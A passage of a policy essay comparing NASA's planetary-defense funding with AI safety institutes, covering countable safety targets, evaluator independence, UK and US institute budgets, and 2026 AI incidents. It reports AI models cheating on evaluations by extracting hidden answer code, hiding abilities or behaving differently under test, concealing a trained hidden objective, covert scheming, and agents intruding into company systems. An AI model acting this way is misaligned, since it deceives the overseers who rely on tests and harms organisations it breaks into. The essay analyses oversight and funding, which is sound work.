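Low cost probably helped the search survive its first twelve years. NASA headquarters had little to gain by ending it, and the astronomers could keep working on very small grants. But low cost was not enough, since the two Australian searches were also cheap and both closed. The American search also had supporters in Congress and enough separate projects to continue if one ended.

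Low cost doesn't explain why the budget grew, because the search was as cheap from 2005 to 2009, when its funding stayed flat, as it was right before the first large increase. At most, the low starting point made the early increases easier to grant. The budget rose by $12.6 million in FY2012 and by $20 million in FY2014. Each increase was about 0.1% of NASA's budget or less, so the agency could afford it without giving up another mission. NEO Surveyor didn't have this advantage, and NASA twice gave it less than it needed.

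The office's small size may even have held back growth, because one full-time official had little time to write the long-term roadmap that senior managers wanted. NASA now expects to finish it six months before NEO Surveyor's earliest launch date. Spacecraft usually take several years to design and build, so even if managers approve a new mission immediately, its most expensive years will come well after spending on NEO Surveyor has fallen.

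## Can AI safety set a countable target and stage a demonstration?

NASA could tell Congress what share of the asteroids it had found, and later it could show that a spacecraft had moved one. AI safety would need a similar measure of progress and a similar demonstration. Writers have often compared AI with an asteroid heading for Earth, but mostly to argue about how worried people should be, which leaves open what a government should pay for.

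### What writers have used the asteroid for

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, MIT physicist Tegmark (2023) asked readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. People would presumably rush to deflect it. Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers in a survey had given AI similar odds, but that the most influential responses had been denial, mockery and resignation.

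Tegmark's title refers to a 2021 film in which politicians and celebrities dismiss astronomers' warnings about a comet. He went through the excuses one at a time, including "It won't hit us for a long time" and "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable". He supported a six-month pause in training the largest AI models, so he was using the asteroid to argue for slowing down rather than for a search program.

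The two sets of odds rest on different kinds of evidence. Astronomers can narrow an asteroid's odds of impact within weeks by observing it, as they did with 2024 YR4. The AI researchers gave personal judgments, and only about one in six of those who received the survey answered it.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet and about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values. By these estimates, AI is 100,000 times as likely to cause one, but the asteroid figure comes from counting asteroids, while the AI figure is Ord's own judgment. Campanella (2024) made a more modest comparison, arguing that an intelligence able to marginalize humanity is plausible in the same way as a future asteroid strike.

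Some skeptics accept the asteroid comparison but draw the opposite lesson. They argue that if extinction by AI is as remote as a large impact, a few specialists can worry about it while everyone else deals with nearer problems. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues for concentrating on present concerns such as military misuse, and points out that a flawed, not very intelligent system could kill millions if it helped control nuclear weapons. Tegmark had already compared that argument to refusing to discuss an approaching asteroid because of climate change.

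Other critics object that astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will be, while nobody can calculate what an advanced AI system will do. This difference matters most for setting a countable target.

### Asteroids stay found

The number of near-Earth objects larger than 140 meters barely changes from one decade to the next, even when astronomers revise their estimate of it. Most orbits are predictable for about a century, so asteroids in the catalog need only occasional checks.

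AI models change much faster. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 tests into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. An evaluator who spent two months testing the leading model would usually finish after another model had overtaken it.

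Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, which makes the turnover look somewhat faster than it is. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0, but each score's uncertainty range was more than 11 points wide. Counting only clear changes would make some leads last longer, though Epoch AI expects the difference to be moderate.

A test result can also go out of date while people are still using the model. Companies connect models to new tools, which may let the models do things they could not do during the test. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Published weights are the closest thing in AI to a cataloged asteroid because the file never changes, but anyone with enough computing power can retrain a copy.

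### Tests that run out of range

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people. METR times them on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the model try each task six times, and fits a curve to the results to find the time horizon.

Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) was using in January take a person eight hours or more. If a model completes nearly all of them, the test can't show whether its true horizon is 20 hours or 200. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Analysis choices also affect the results more near the top of the range. When METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake in March, the horizons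 of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of older models fell by less.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's November update to its tests added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. So for now, people have to keep inventing harder tests as the models improve.

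The writer Ramez Naam thinks that time horizons exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites OpenAI's internal records, in which the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. METR also cautions that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work.

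Even a perfectly measured time horizon would make a poor budget target because it tracks how capable AI has become, whereas survey completeness tracks how much of the danger NASA has dealt with.

Unlike asteroids, AI models can also interfere with their own measurement. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

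A model might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. The September 2026 version of China's official AI safety framework warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide their abilities, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026).

### What could still be counted

No single number is likely to cover all of AI safety, but governments could count narrower things, such as the four in the table. A safety case, in the third row, is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

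| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Who could measure it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Frontier models that outsiders tested before release | All frontier models released that year | An AI safety institute that companies must notify of releases | Allow only a short, narrow test |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents that companies reported | Estimated number of serious incidents | A regulator with access to company logs | Monitor less, or define "serious" narrowly |
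| Safety case review | Systems whose safety case independent reviewers accepted | Frontier systems in use, including inside companies | A regulator or AI safety institute | Choose lenient reviewers, or write the case for a very limited use |
| Known failures | Serious failures with a remedy that outsiders found to work | All serious failures on a dated public list | Independent evaluators | Restrict access so that evaluators find fewer failures |

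Safety case review is the hardest of the four to start with because companies publish few complete safety cases. Data exist for parts of the other three.

### Counting outside tests

METR keeps a dated log of its time horizons and Epoch AI lists release dates, so we can count how many recent models had a published outside measurement. Epoch AI's table includes eight models released from February to April 2026 that score at least 155 on its index. By May 8, METR had published time horizons for four of the eight: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

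The percentage depends heavily on what we call a frontier model. The eight include GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which are stronger versions of two others on the list. If we count each pair as one model, METR's share rises to four out of six, or 67%. If we lower the cutoff to 150 points, the table adds four models and the share falls to 33%. METR would have done the same work in each case, so a government would have to settle the definition before it set a target.

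All four time horizons came out 15 to 55 days after the models did. Someone may still have tested the models before release, because other organizations test models too and METR says its list isn't a complete record. A government could count pre-release tests only if companies disclosed them all. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

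In a simple count, a quick test would also get the same credit as a thorough one. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its September release and tested its capabilities on five tasks. It did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, meaning whether it would act as its developers intend. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

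More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what makes an outside evaluation credible. The signatories say evaluators should keep full editorial control and no payment should depend on what they find. Neither of METR's two tests would clearly meet the condition on editorial control. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported wider doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes between letting evaluators in and getting useful results from them.

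It is easier to count whether companies publish any safety results. According to Arab 48, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine of those 31 had results available by launch.

SemiAnalysis cautioned that companies may have run tests without publishing them. It also counted each size and version of a model separately, so results for the main model did not count for the others. A company could therefore improve its percentage by giving fewer versions their own names.

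### Counting incidents and known failures

Nobody knows how many serious incidents AI companies have had. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if the allegation is right, it doesn't show that OpenAI is more dangerous than a company with five known incidents, because that company may not have been looking for incidents.

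AI safety could borrow the method astronomers use to estimate how many asteroids they have missed. Suppose an outside monitor searches a company's logs and finds 40 serious incidents, 30 of which the company had already reported. The company is then probably reporting about 75% of its incidents. Reporting more would raise that percentage, whereas it would make the company look worse under a plain count. The method has the same weakness as it does for asteroids, because an incident that is hard for the company to notice is probably hard for the monitor to notice too.

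Better information exists on whether companies fix known problems. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant risk. It found a public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company for 25 of these, or 14%.

The true share may be higher, because companies can fix a problem without announcing it or without crediting the outsiders who found it. But the researchers counted documented responses without requiring proof that the fixes worked, so the share of problems with a working fix may be lower.

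Evaluators keep finding new problems, so a government would need to base its target on a fixed list. It could publish the 179 findings with a date and set a target of remedying 90% of them within two years. Companies would then need working remedies for 162 findings, or 137 more even if all 25 documented responses work. Evaluators would have to retest each problem on the company's current models, because otherwise a company could clear its list by retiring old models.

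This would be the closest equivalent to the 140-meter target, but the list would contain only dangers that somebody had already found, whereas astronomers are searching for undiscovered asteroids.

Flaws in ordinary software are more like asteroids than AI models are, because a flaw usually stays fixed once programmers repair it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. A government could easily count the flaws that companies repair within 30 days. But that count would measure protection against hacking, which is only one of the dangers from AI, and programmers add new flaws all the time.

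### What would match DART

DART had a success threshold set in advance, and its result was easy for outsiders to measure and for anyone to understand. Some recent AI work has one or two of these three features.

An experiment at Anthropic comes fairly close to such a demonstration. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a goal that it would not admit to, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which had access to neither the data nor the internal workings, failed.

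The experiment had a definite right answer, which is rare in AI safety. But Anthropic both planted the goal and ran the exercise. The experiment also used only one model, which had a hidden goal, so it couldn't show how often auditors would raise a false alarm about a harmless one.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to consult written principles against covert behavior, such as secretly withholding or distorting information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025).

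A legislator could understand that result, and Apollo gave it some outside scrutiny. However, the researchers also found evidence that models act covertly less often when they realize they are being tested. Part of the drop may therefore come from models recognizing tests more often, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher.

METR made a more independent measurement inside Anthropic in October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Newsroom America gives the result as possibly a factor of two, which anyone can understand. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning as they could check DART's. The assessment also measured a possible danger, which is more like finding an asteroid than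 deflecting one.

The agreements OpenAI announced in November with four outside evaluators may produce something better. Apollo will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. If Apollo announced in advance what detection rate would count as a success, its report could resemble DART's. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyze OpenAI's models during training. ITPro reports that Goodfire will publish its findings, but that its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers.

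A closer match would be a larger version of Anthropic's experiment, run by outsiders. They could take 20 copies of a leading model and toss a coin for each one to decide whether to give it a harmful hidden goal. Auditors would then say which copies had one, and the organizers would announce beforehand that at least 18 correct answers counted as success. Someone guessing would get 18 or more right about once in 5,000 attempts.

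Like DART, this demonstration would prove little about other targets. A deliberately planted goal may be easier to find than one that develops by accident during training, and the auditors' methods might fail on the next model. A successful demonstration may not bring in money either, since DART's success had no clear effect on NASA's budget.

### Whether partial measures still help a budget

One reply is that NASA's target also covered only part of the risk, and it still helped the agency argue for funding. On this view, a numerical target with a cost estimate is more useful in a budget request than a complete measure of safety.

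We can roughly estimate how much work outside testing would take. METR says measuring one model's time horizon takes at least one to two weeks. Seventeen models led Epoch AI's index in 28 months, or about seven a year, so testing every new leader would take one team at least 7 to 14 weeks a year. At the rate of early 2026, about 32 models a year would score above 155 points, and testing all of them would take at least 32 to 64 weeks of work. An AI safety institute could put either program in a budget request, though it would also have to pay people to write harder tests.

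Companies might accept some of this counting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that governments should require AI developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI also reports that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. But this figure measures effort, and a company can increase it by relabeling other work as safety.

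An easy target could also limit funding, as NASA's first target may have done. If the goal were one outside test per frontier model, companies could probably meet it quickly with short tests, and legislators might conclude the job was done. A target of fixing 90% of known failures would avoid this problem, since only 14% have a documented response.

That target is also a weaker argument for public money. When NASA fell behind, Congress could help by paying for a telescope. If AI companies leave known failures unfixed, the obvious response is a rule or a fine, and an AI safety institute would need extra money mainly for retesting. Governments have seldom imposed such rules or fines. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in the Belfer Center study, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

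## Can AI safety copy the supporters, the low cost and the institutional home?

Retesting AI models takes staff, computers and access to the models, and some governments have set up AI safety institutes to do it. The British and American institutes are the closest equivalents to NASA's planetary defense office. Both governments announced theirs in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute, and both have since removed "safety" from the name.

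### What the two institutes have to work with

The UK AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and received £240 million over four years in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In its research plans to 2029/30, DSIT (2025) allocates the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year, which it describes as enough to maintain current operations.

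The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a bigger center, estimates the center's FY2026 funding at closer to $15 million, because it also had part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

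| | UK AI Security Institute | US center | NASA planetary defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest budget | £60 million in 2026/27 (about $80 million) | Up to $10 million in FY2026 | About $340 million in FY2026 |
| Plan or request | £60 million a year to 2029/30 | $27 million for FY2027 | $284 million for NEO Surveyor alone in FY2027 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Money for roughly 30 to 40 people | One full-time civil servant in the office in May 2025; most of the work is done elsewhere |
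| Basis in law | No law of its own | No law of its own | Search target in law since 2005 |
| Budget protection | Published four-year plan | A ceiling inside NIST's AI budget | Its own budget line |

The staff figure for the US center is an estimate. IFP calculates that each employee costs about $350,000 a year including overhead, so $10 million to $15 million would pay for 29 to 43 people if none of it went to computing.

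The four-year plan gives the British institute more certainty than NASA's program has, because Congress funds planetary defense one year at a time. But DSIT says its figures are a guide and that it may move money between programs. The institute's budget also falls from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in 2029/30, a cut of about a sixth after inflation if prices rise by 2% a year. Over the same years, DSIT plans to more than double the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, from £184 million to £400 million. The government evidently had money for new research and chose to keep spending on AI testing roughly level.

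The statement accompanying the US spending law for FY2026 told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research, including "up to" $10 million for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. Because of the words "up to", NIST could spend less than $10 million on the center and still follow the instructions. Planetary defense was in a similar position before it got its own budget line, when it was a small part of a larger research account.

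FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has also never passed a law establishing the center. NASA created its planetary defense office without a special law too, but the 140-meter target had already been law for ten years. A NASA administrator who reorganized the office would still have had to search for asteroids, whereas a Commerce secretary can legally give the AI center different work.

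Private spending is harder to compare. AI companies do not publish comparable figures for safety research, and any total would depend on whether it included ordinary work on making products reliable. Donors support independent evaluators such as METR, but grantmakers define AI safety in different ways, so a sum of their grants would look more precise than it is.

Some members of Congress have proposed the EPIC Act, which would create a nonprofit foundation through which philanthropists and companies could support NIST's work, including the US center. IFP favors the bill but says the center would still need public money for its core work. The B612 Foundation's failed attempt to pay for a space telescope suggests the same. Donations could pay for fellowships and small projects, as they did for asteroid hunters, but if AI companies donated, they would be helping to fund the body that tests them.

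### What changed with the names

In February 2025, the UK government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name of its AI institute and said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as the use of AI for cyberattacks or to help make chemical or biological weapons. The American change went further. In the US Commerce Department's announcement, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and the department said its renamed center would be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

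The argument for renaming also worked for the asteroid search, which got its first large funding increases when NASA needed asteroids for astronauts to visit. The Trump administration wants to compete with China and protect national security, and it can more easily support a center that helps with both than an institute the Biden administration founded for safety. The center survived the change of president and kept the same $10 million in funding. For FY2027 the White House requested $27 million, and IFP reports that the extra $16 million was for rapid testing of advanced AI, evaluations of Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and tracking AI progress in the United States and abroad.

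The new name has preserved the center's budget without increasing it, since Congress has not yet approved the request. Concern about China has most clearly benefited a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces controls on exports, including AI chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbies for the bureau and for NIST, says the bureau's budget rose by 25% to $235 million in FY2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for FY2027, a further 76% increase. Program alignment seems to be bringing in money here, but mostly for controlling who gets AI chips.

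The case against renaming is that the work changes with the name. A presentation by NIST (2026) in March listed the center's five focus areas:

- Help American businesses and others adopt AI.
- Encourage other countries to adopt American AI.
- Track competition with China.
- Support the secure deployment of American AI.
- Protect American AI from adversaries.

Only the fourth of these comes close to testing whether an American model is dangerous, and none mentions that people could lose control of one. The FY2026 spending package went further by directing NIST to evaluate both American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

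The center's work is broader than the list. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the center to measure how much AI models help people with knowledge that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 advanced models. The best model answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. The partnership began in February 2025, before the first renaming, so at least one safety project continued under all three names.

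But the center has stopped publishing its own reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why. The reason isn't public, and the center's first renaming doesn't seem to explain it, since that came more than a year earlier. Frequent changes of leadership may be part of the reason. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the center as acting director.

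Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think the connection could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, because a president is more likely to fund, and to interfere with, an office that is useful to him.

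The British institute has kept more of its original work. DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, has access agreements with the major developers, and has published a report on trends in frontier AI. That report covered the risk of losing control of AI systems as well as security. Many other evaluators use the institute's free testing software, Inspect. So the renaming didn't have to narrow the institute's work, at least under a government that still wanted it done.

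NASA's asteroid search also did some unrelated work for its richer partner, the astronaut program, such as looking for asteroids small enough to capture. But the people planning astronaut missions lost nothing if an asteroid turned out to be dangerous. The US center is supposed to find flaws in American AI and also encourage people to adopt it, which is harder after a bad test result. When the astronaut mission ended, the asteroid search still had a target set by law. But no law will require the center to go back to testing for safety if a future administration loses interest in competing with China over AI.

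### Whether a small budget would protect them

Closing the US center would save almost nothing, as was true of the early asteroid search. But the center takes a larger share of its parent agency's budget. Its $10 million is about 0.5% of NIST's $1.85 billion for FY2026, while the asteroid search took 0.02% of NASA's budget in FY2009.

This also makes growth harder. The big early increases in asteroid funding were each about 0.1% of NASA's budget or less. Raising the center's appropriation from $10 million to the requested $27 million would take almost 1% of NIST's appropriation, and raising it to the $84 million IFP recommends would take 4%. NIST may also have less money to share, since the Senate committee proposes $1.1 billion for the agency in FY2027. The committee's published summary gives no figure for the center.

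IFP also priced a cheaper version. For $26 million a year, the center could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers and write basic standards. For $84 million, it could do everything the administration asks of it in the AI Action Plan, including more frequent tests and closer work with intelligence agencies. IFP spoke to evaluation organizations and compared its estimates with the British institute's staffing. At the British institute's cost per employee, $84 million would pay for about 185 people.

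Some of its other figures are less convincing. IFP says the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of total government spending that Britain devotes to its institute. But the institute's £66 million is only about 0.005% of Britain's total public spending of about £1.3 trillion a year. The same share of roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending would be about $350 million.

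IFP's estimate for testing may also be too low in later years. IFP says tests can run for many years without major updates, so the center could hire more engineers at first and then move them to other work. But METR has had to keep adding harder tasks. These cost more to prepare, because evaluators have to pay skilled people to do them for comparison, and harder tasks take those people longer.

Suppose an evaluator pays three professionals $100 an hour to complete each of 50 tasks. If each task takes eight hours, the bill is $120,000. If each takes 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the bill is $2.4 million, almost a quarter of the center's appropriation. Computing costs would probably rise too, because a model uses more computing when it works on a task for longer. IFP sets aside an amount equal to 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, or about $6 million of its $84 million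 budget.

The asteroid search also became expensive, but only after astronomers had spent more than a decade finding most of the large objects. AI evaluation may become more expensive every time companies release a much better generation of models.

AI safety also faces more competition for staff than asteroid defense does. Engineers who can test advanced AI have many employers offering them several times the pay, while university astronomers who find asteroids have few. The US center can usually pay a scientist at most about $195,000 a year, though special hiring rules allow more for senior people. At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave this as a reason the center needed more money. He wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty", which would make hiring easier but leave the center continually training new people.

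The center does save money in one of the ways the asteroid search did, by using equipment that other people paid for. Companies have already built the models, just as universities and the Air Force had built the telescopes, so the institutes mostly need access. But the companies can limit or withdraw that access, whereas nobody could stop astronomers from looking at the sky.

Low cost therefore protects these institutes less. It removes one reason to close them, but someone who dislikes their findings has another, and can act against them without closing them. In November 2026, the US center still had its $10 million but had no permanent director and no new public reports.

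### Supporters who have money at stake

Astronomers asking for telescopes had to overcome ridicule and indifference, but no industry lost money when they found an asteroid. AI companies could lose a lot of money if an institute found their products dangerous. They also employ many of the people who know how to test those products.

Even so, some companies have supported the institutes. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the US center more money, according to the Associated Press. Americans for Responsible Innovation organized a letter supporting more funding for NIST, and two dozen advocacy groups, universities and AI companies signed it. Congress raised NIST's budget from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion for FY2026, but the center's share stayed at $10 million.

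Companies may support the center because they want a friendly tester with little power. A voluntary evaluation by a government body makes a product look safer, and a company loses little by supporting the evaluator if it can't block a release. Companies may also support federal rules to escape stricter state ones. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have authorized $100 million a year for the center for three years and stopped states from regulating the development of the most advanced models. A company could support that draft for its limits on state regulation without caring much about the center.

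On a favorable reading, AI companies could be useful supporters even though they have a financial interest. The Maryland laboratory that built DART and the German firms that built Hera also wanted money, and planetary defense still benefited from their support. AI companies have far more lobbyists than the asteroid scientists ever had. They also have a legitimate reason to want competent public testing, because one company's disaster could lead to harsh rules for all of them.

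The Maryland laboratory gained when the government spent more on planetary defense, and it had no reason to want the DART spacecraft to miss. AI companies, by contrast, gain little directly from the center's budget and have a large stake in its conclusions. I think their support is useful for getting the center started but does little to ensure its independence.

Carmakers have a great deal of money at stake, yet they live with public testing. The US government crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and uses them to set national standards, according to the Associated Press. Carmakers cannot avoid the tests by withdrawing from a voluntary agreement. An AI institute would be in a similar position to the government's car testers if the law guaranteed it access to models and let it publish its findings.

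Companies' responses to a stricter bill would be better evidence than their letters. Trahan has been reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws, expand the reporting of safety incidents, and require audits when AI systems help build new ones. Obernolte, her coauthor, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the companies that asked for regulation also support this version, the favorable reading will look much stronger.

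Other industries might be better supporters than AI companies. After Anthropic released its Mythos model in spring 2026, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an urgent meeting about cyberattacks. Banks have money and lobbyists. Such attacks would hurt them, and they earn nothing from selling the models. The asteroid program never had a rich industry that felt threatened in this way. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has already gone further than most AI companies by calling for mandatory incident reports, legal liability and government power to stop the release of catastrophically risky models.

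AI safety also has supporters in Congress from both parties, just as the asteroid search had George Brown and Dana Rohrabacher. In November more than two dozen House members joined the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its three leaders is George Whitesides, the Democrat who asked NASA in 2025 whether it should spend more on planetary defense. When an AI system goes wrong, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts to find out why and advise Congress.

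Obernolte sponsored H.R. 9363, the bill that would do most for the center's legal position. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032. The text of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) also calls for a study of the center's powers, its funding and whether it belongs where it is in the Commerce Department.

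Obernolte proposed raising the amount to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it. NASA's supporters had an advantage here because expert panels had published cost estimates that Congress could use. Like the early asteroid bills, this bill would not itself provide any money.

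### After the incidents of 2026

AI has now had its own triggering events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, and later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had gotten into three organizations' systems during tests. These were real intrusions, so they are closer to the Chelyabinsk explosion than to a comet hitting Jupiter, though nobody was reported hurt.

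The AI intrusions fit most of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event because they were sudden, harmed particular organizations, and showed how much worse a later incident could be. Unlike the comet's collision with Jupiter, which observatories around the world watched, the intrusions are known to the public largely because companies disclosed them and let a few outsiders investigate.

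The order of events shows how little of the later policy we can credit to these incidents:

- **2025:** California passes a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.
- **Spring 2026:** New York finishes amending its own law on advanced AI, which takes effect in January 2027.
- **April 2026:** The White House requests $27 million for the US center.
- **June 2026:** An executive order asks companies for early access to their models, and the House science committee approves H.R. 9363.
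- **July 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the intrusions.
- **September 2026:** President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.
- **November 2026:** House members form the AI safety caucus.

Both state laws and the request for more money came before the July disclosures. IFP says the White House prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos. Anyone who looks only at FY2027 spending might credit the incidents with an increase that was already in the request. The same mistake is easy to make with the FY2014 asteroid budget, which came out eight weeks after Chelyabinsk but was probably settled before it.

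The release of Mythos may have had more effect than the intrusions. According to IFP, officials set up a White House task force within days. The executive order and the House bills followed within months. If the release did have more effect, officials were responding mainly to a demonstration of what a model could do, before it had caused a disaster. That is encouraging for people who want to act early, though the government had already planned some of this work in its 2025 AI Action Plan.

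The July incidents did help existing proposals. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Obernolte told Kratsios that it "underscores the urgency" of the center's work and that the center would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that the center could use more resources. The comet helped the asteroid survey plan in much the same way in 1994.

The September accord is the most visible result so far, but it has no legal force and brought the center no money. The White House has since set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks. After Chelyabinsk, governments also formed groups and wrote plans more readily than they provided new money.

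As of early December 2026, the incidents had not led to any new appropriation for the US center. The government was still running on the stopgap law, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's chair had not announced when members would debate its bills. The center probably can't begin the expanded testing until it has a full budget.

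This matches the asteroid record so far, in which Congress responded to events with mandates long before it provided funds, but it is too early to call it the same pattern. Congress passed the George E. Brown Act a year after the Apophis alarm and made the first large appropriation almost six years after the Act. Only five months have passed since the July disclosures, and Congress has not yet passed even the mandate.

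The November 2026 elections could speed this up. Democrats won both chambers, and Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which a majority of voters called AI and data centers a major factor in their vote. No poll has shown asteroids mattering nearly that much to voters. But the question combined AI with data centers, and many people object to data centers because of electricity prices or noise, which a larger testing budget would not reduce.

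The tech industry is already making requests of the new majority. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, an industry group, wants Congress to set AI safety standards and hopes for more attention to consumer protection and access to AI's benefits.

AI safety will have to compete even with other AI issues for the new Congress's time. In November much of the attention went to Nvidia, after a scandal over its chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset led to demands for tighter chip controls. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House committee on AI because they want to keep their own authority over the subject. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, including H.R. 9363, will expire, and its supporters will have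 to reintroduce it.
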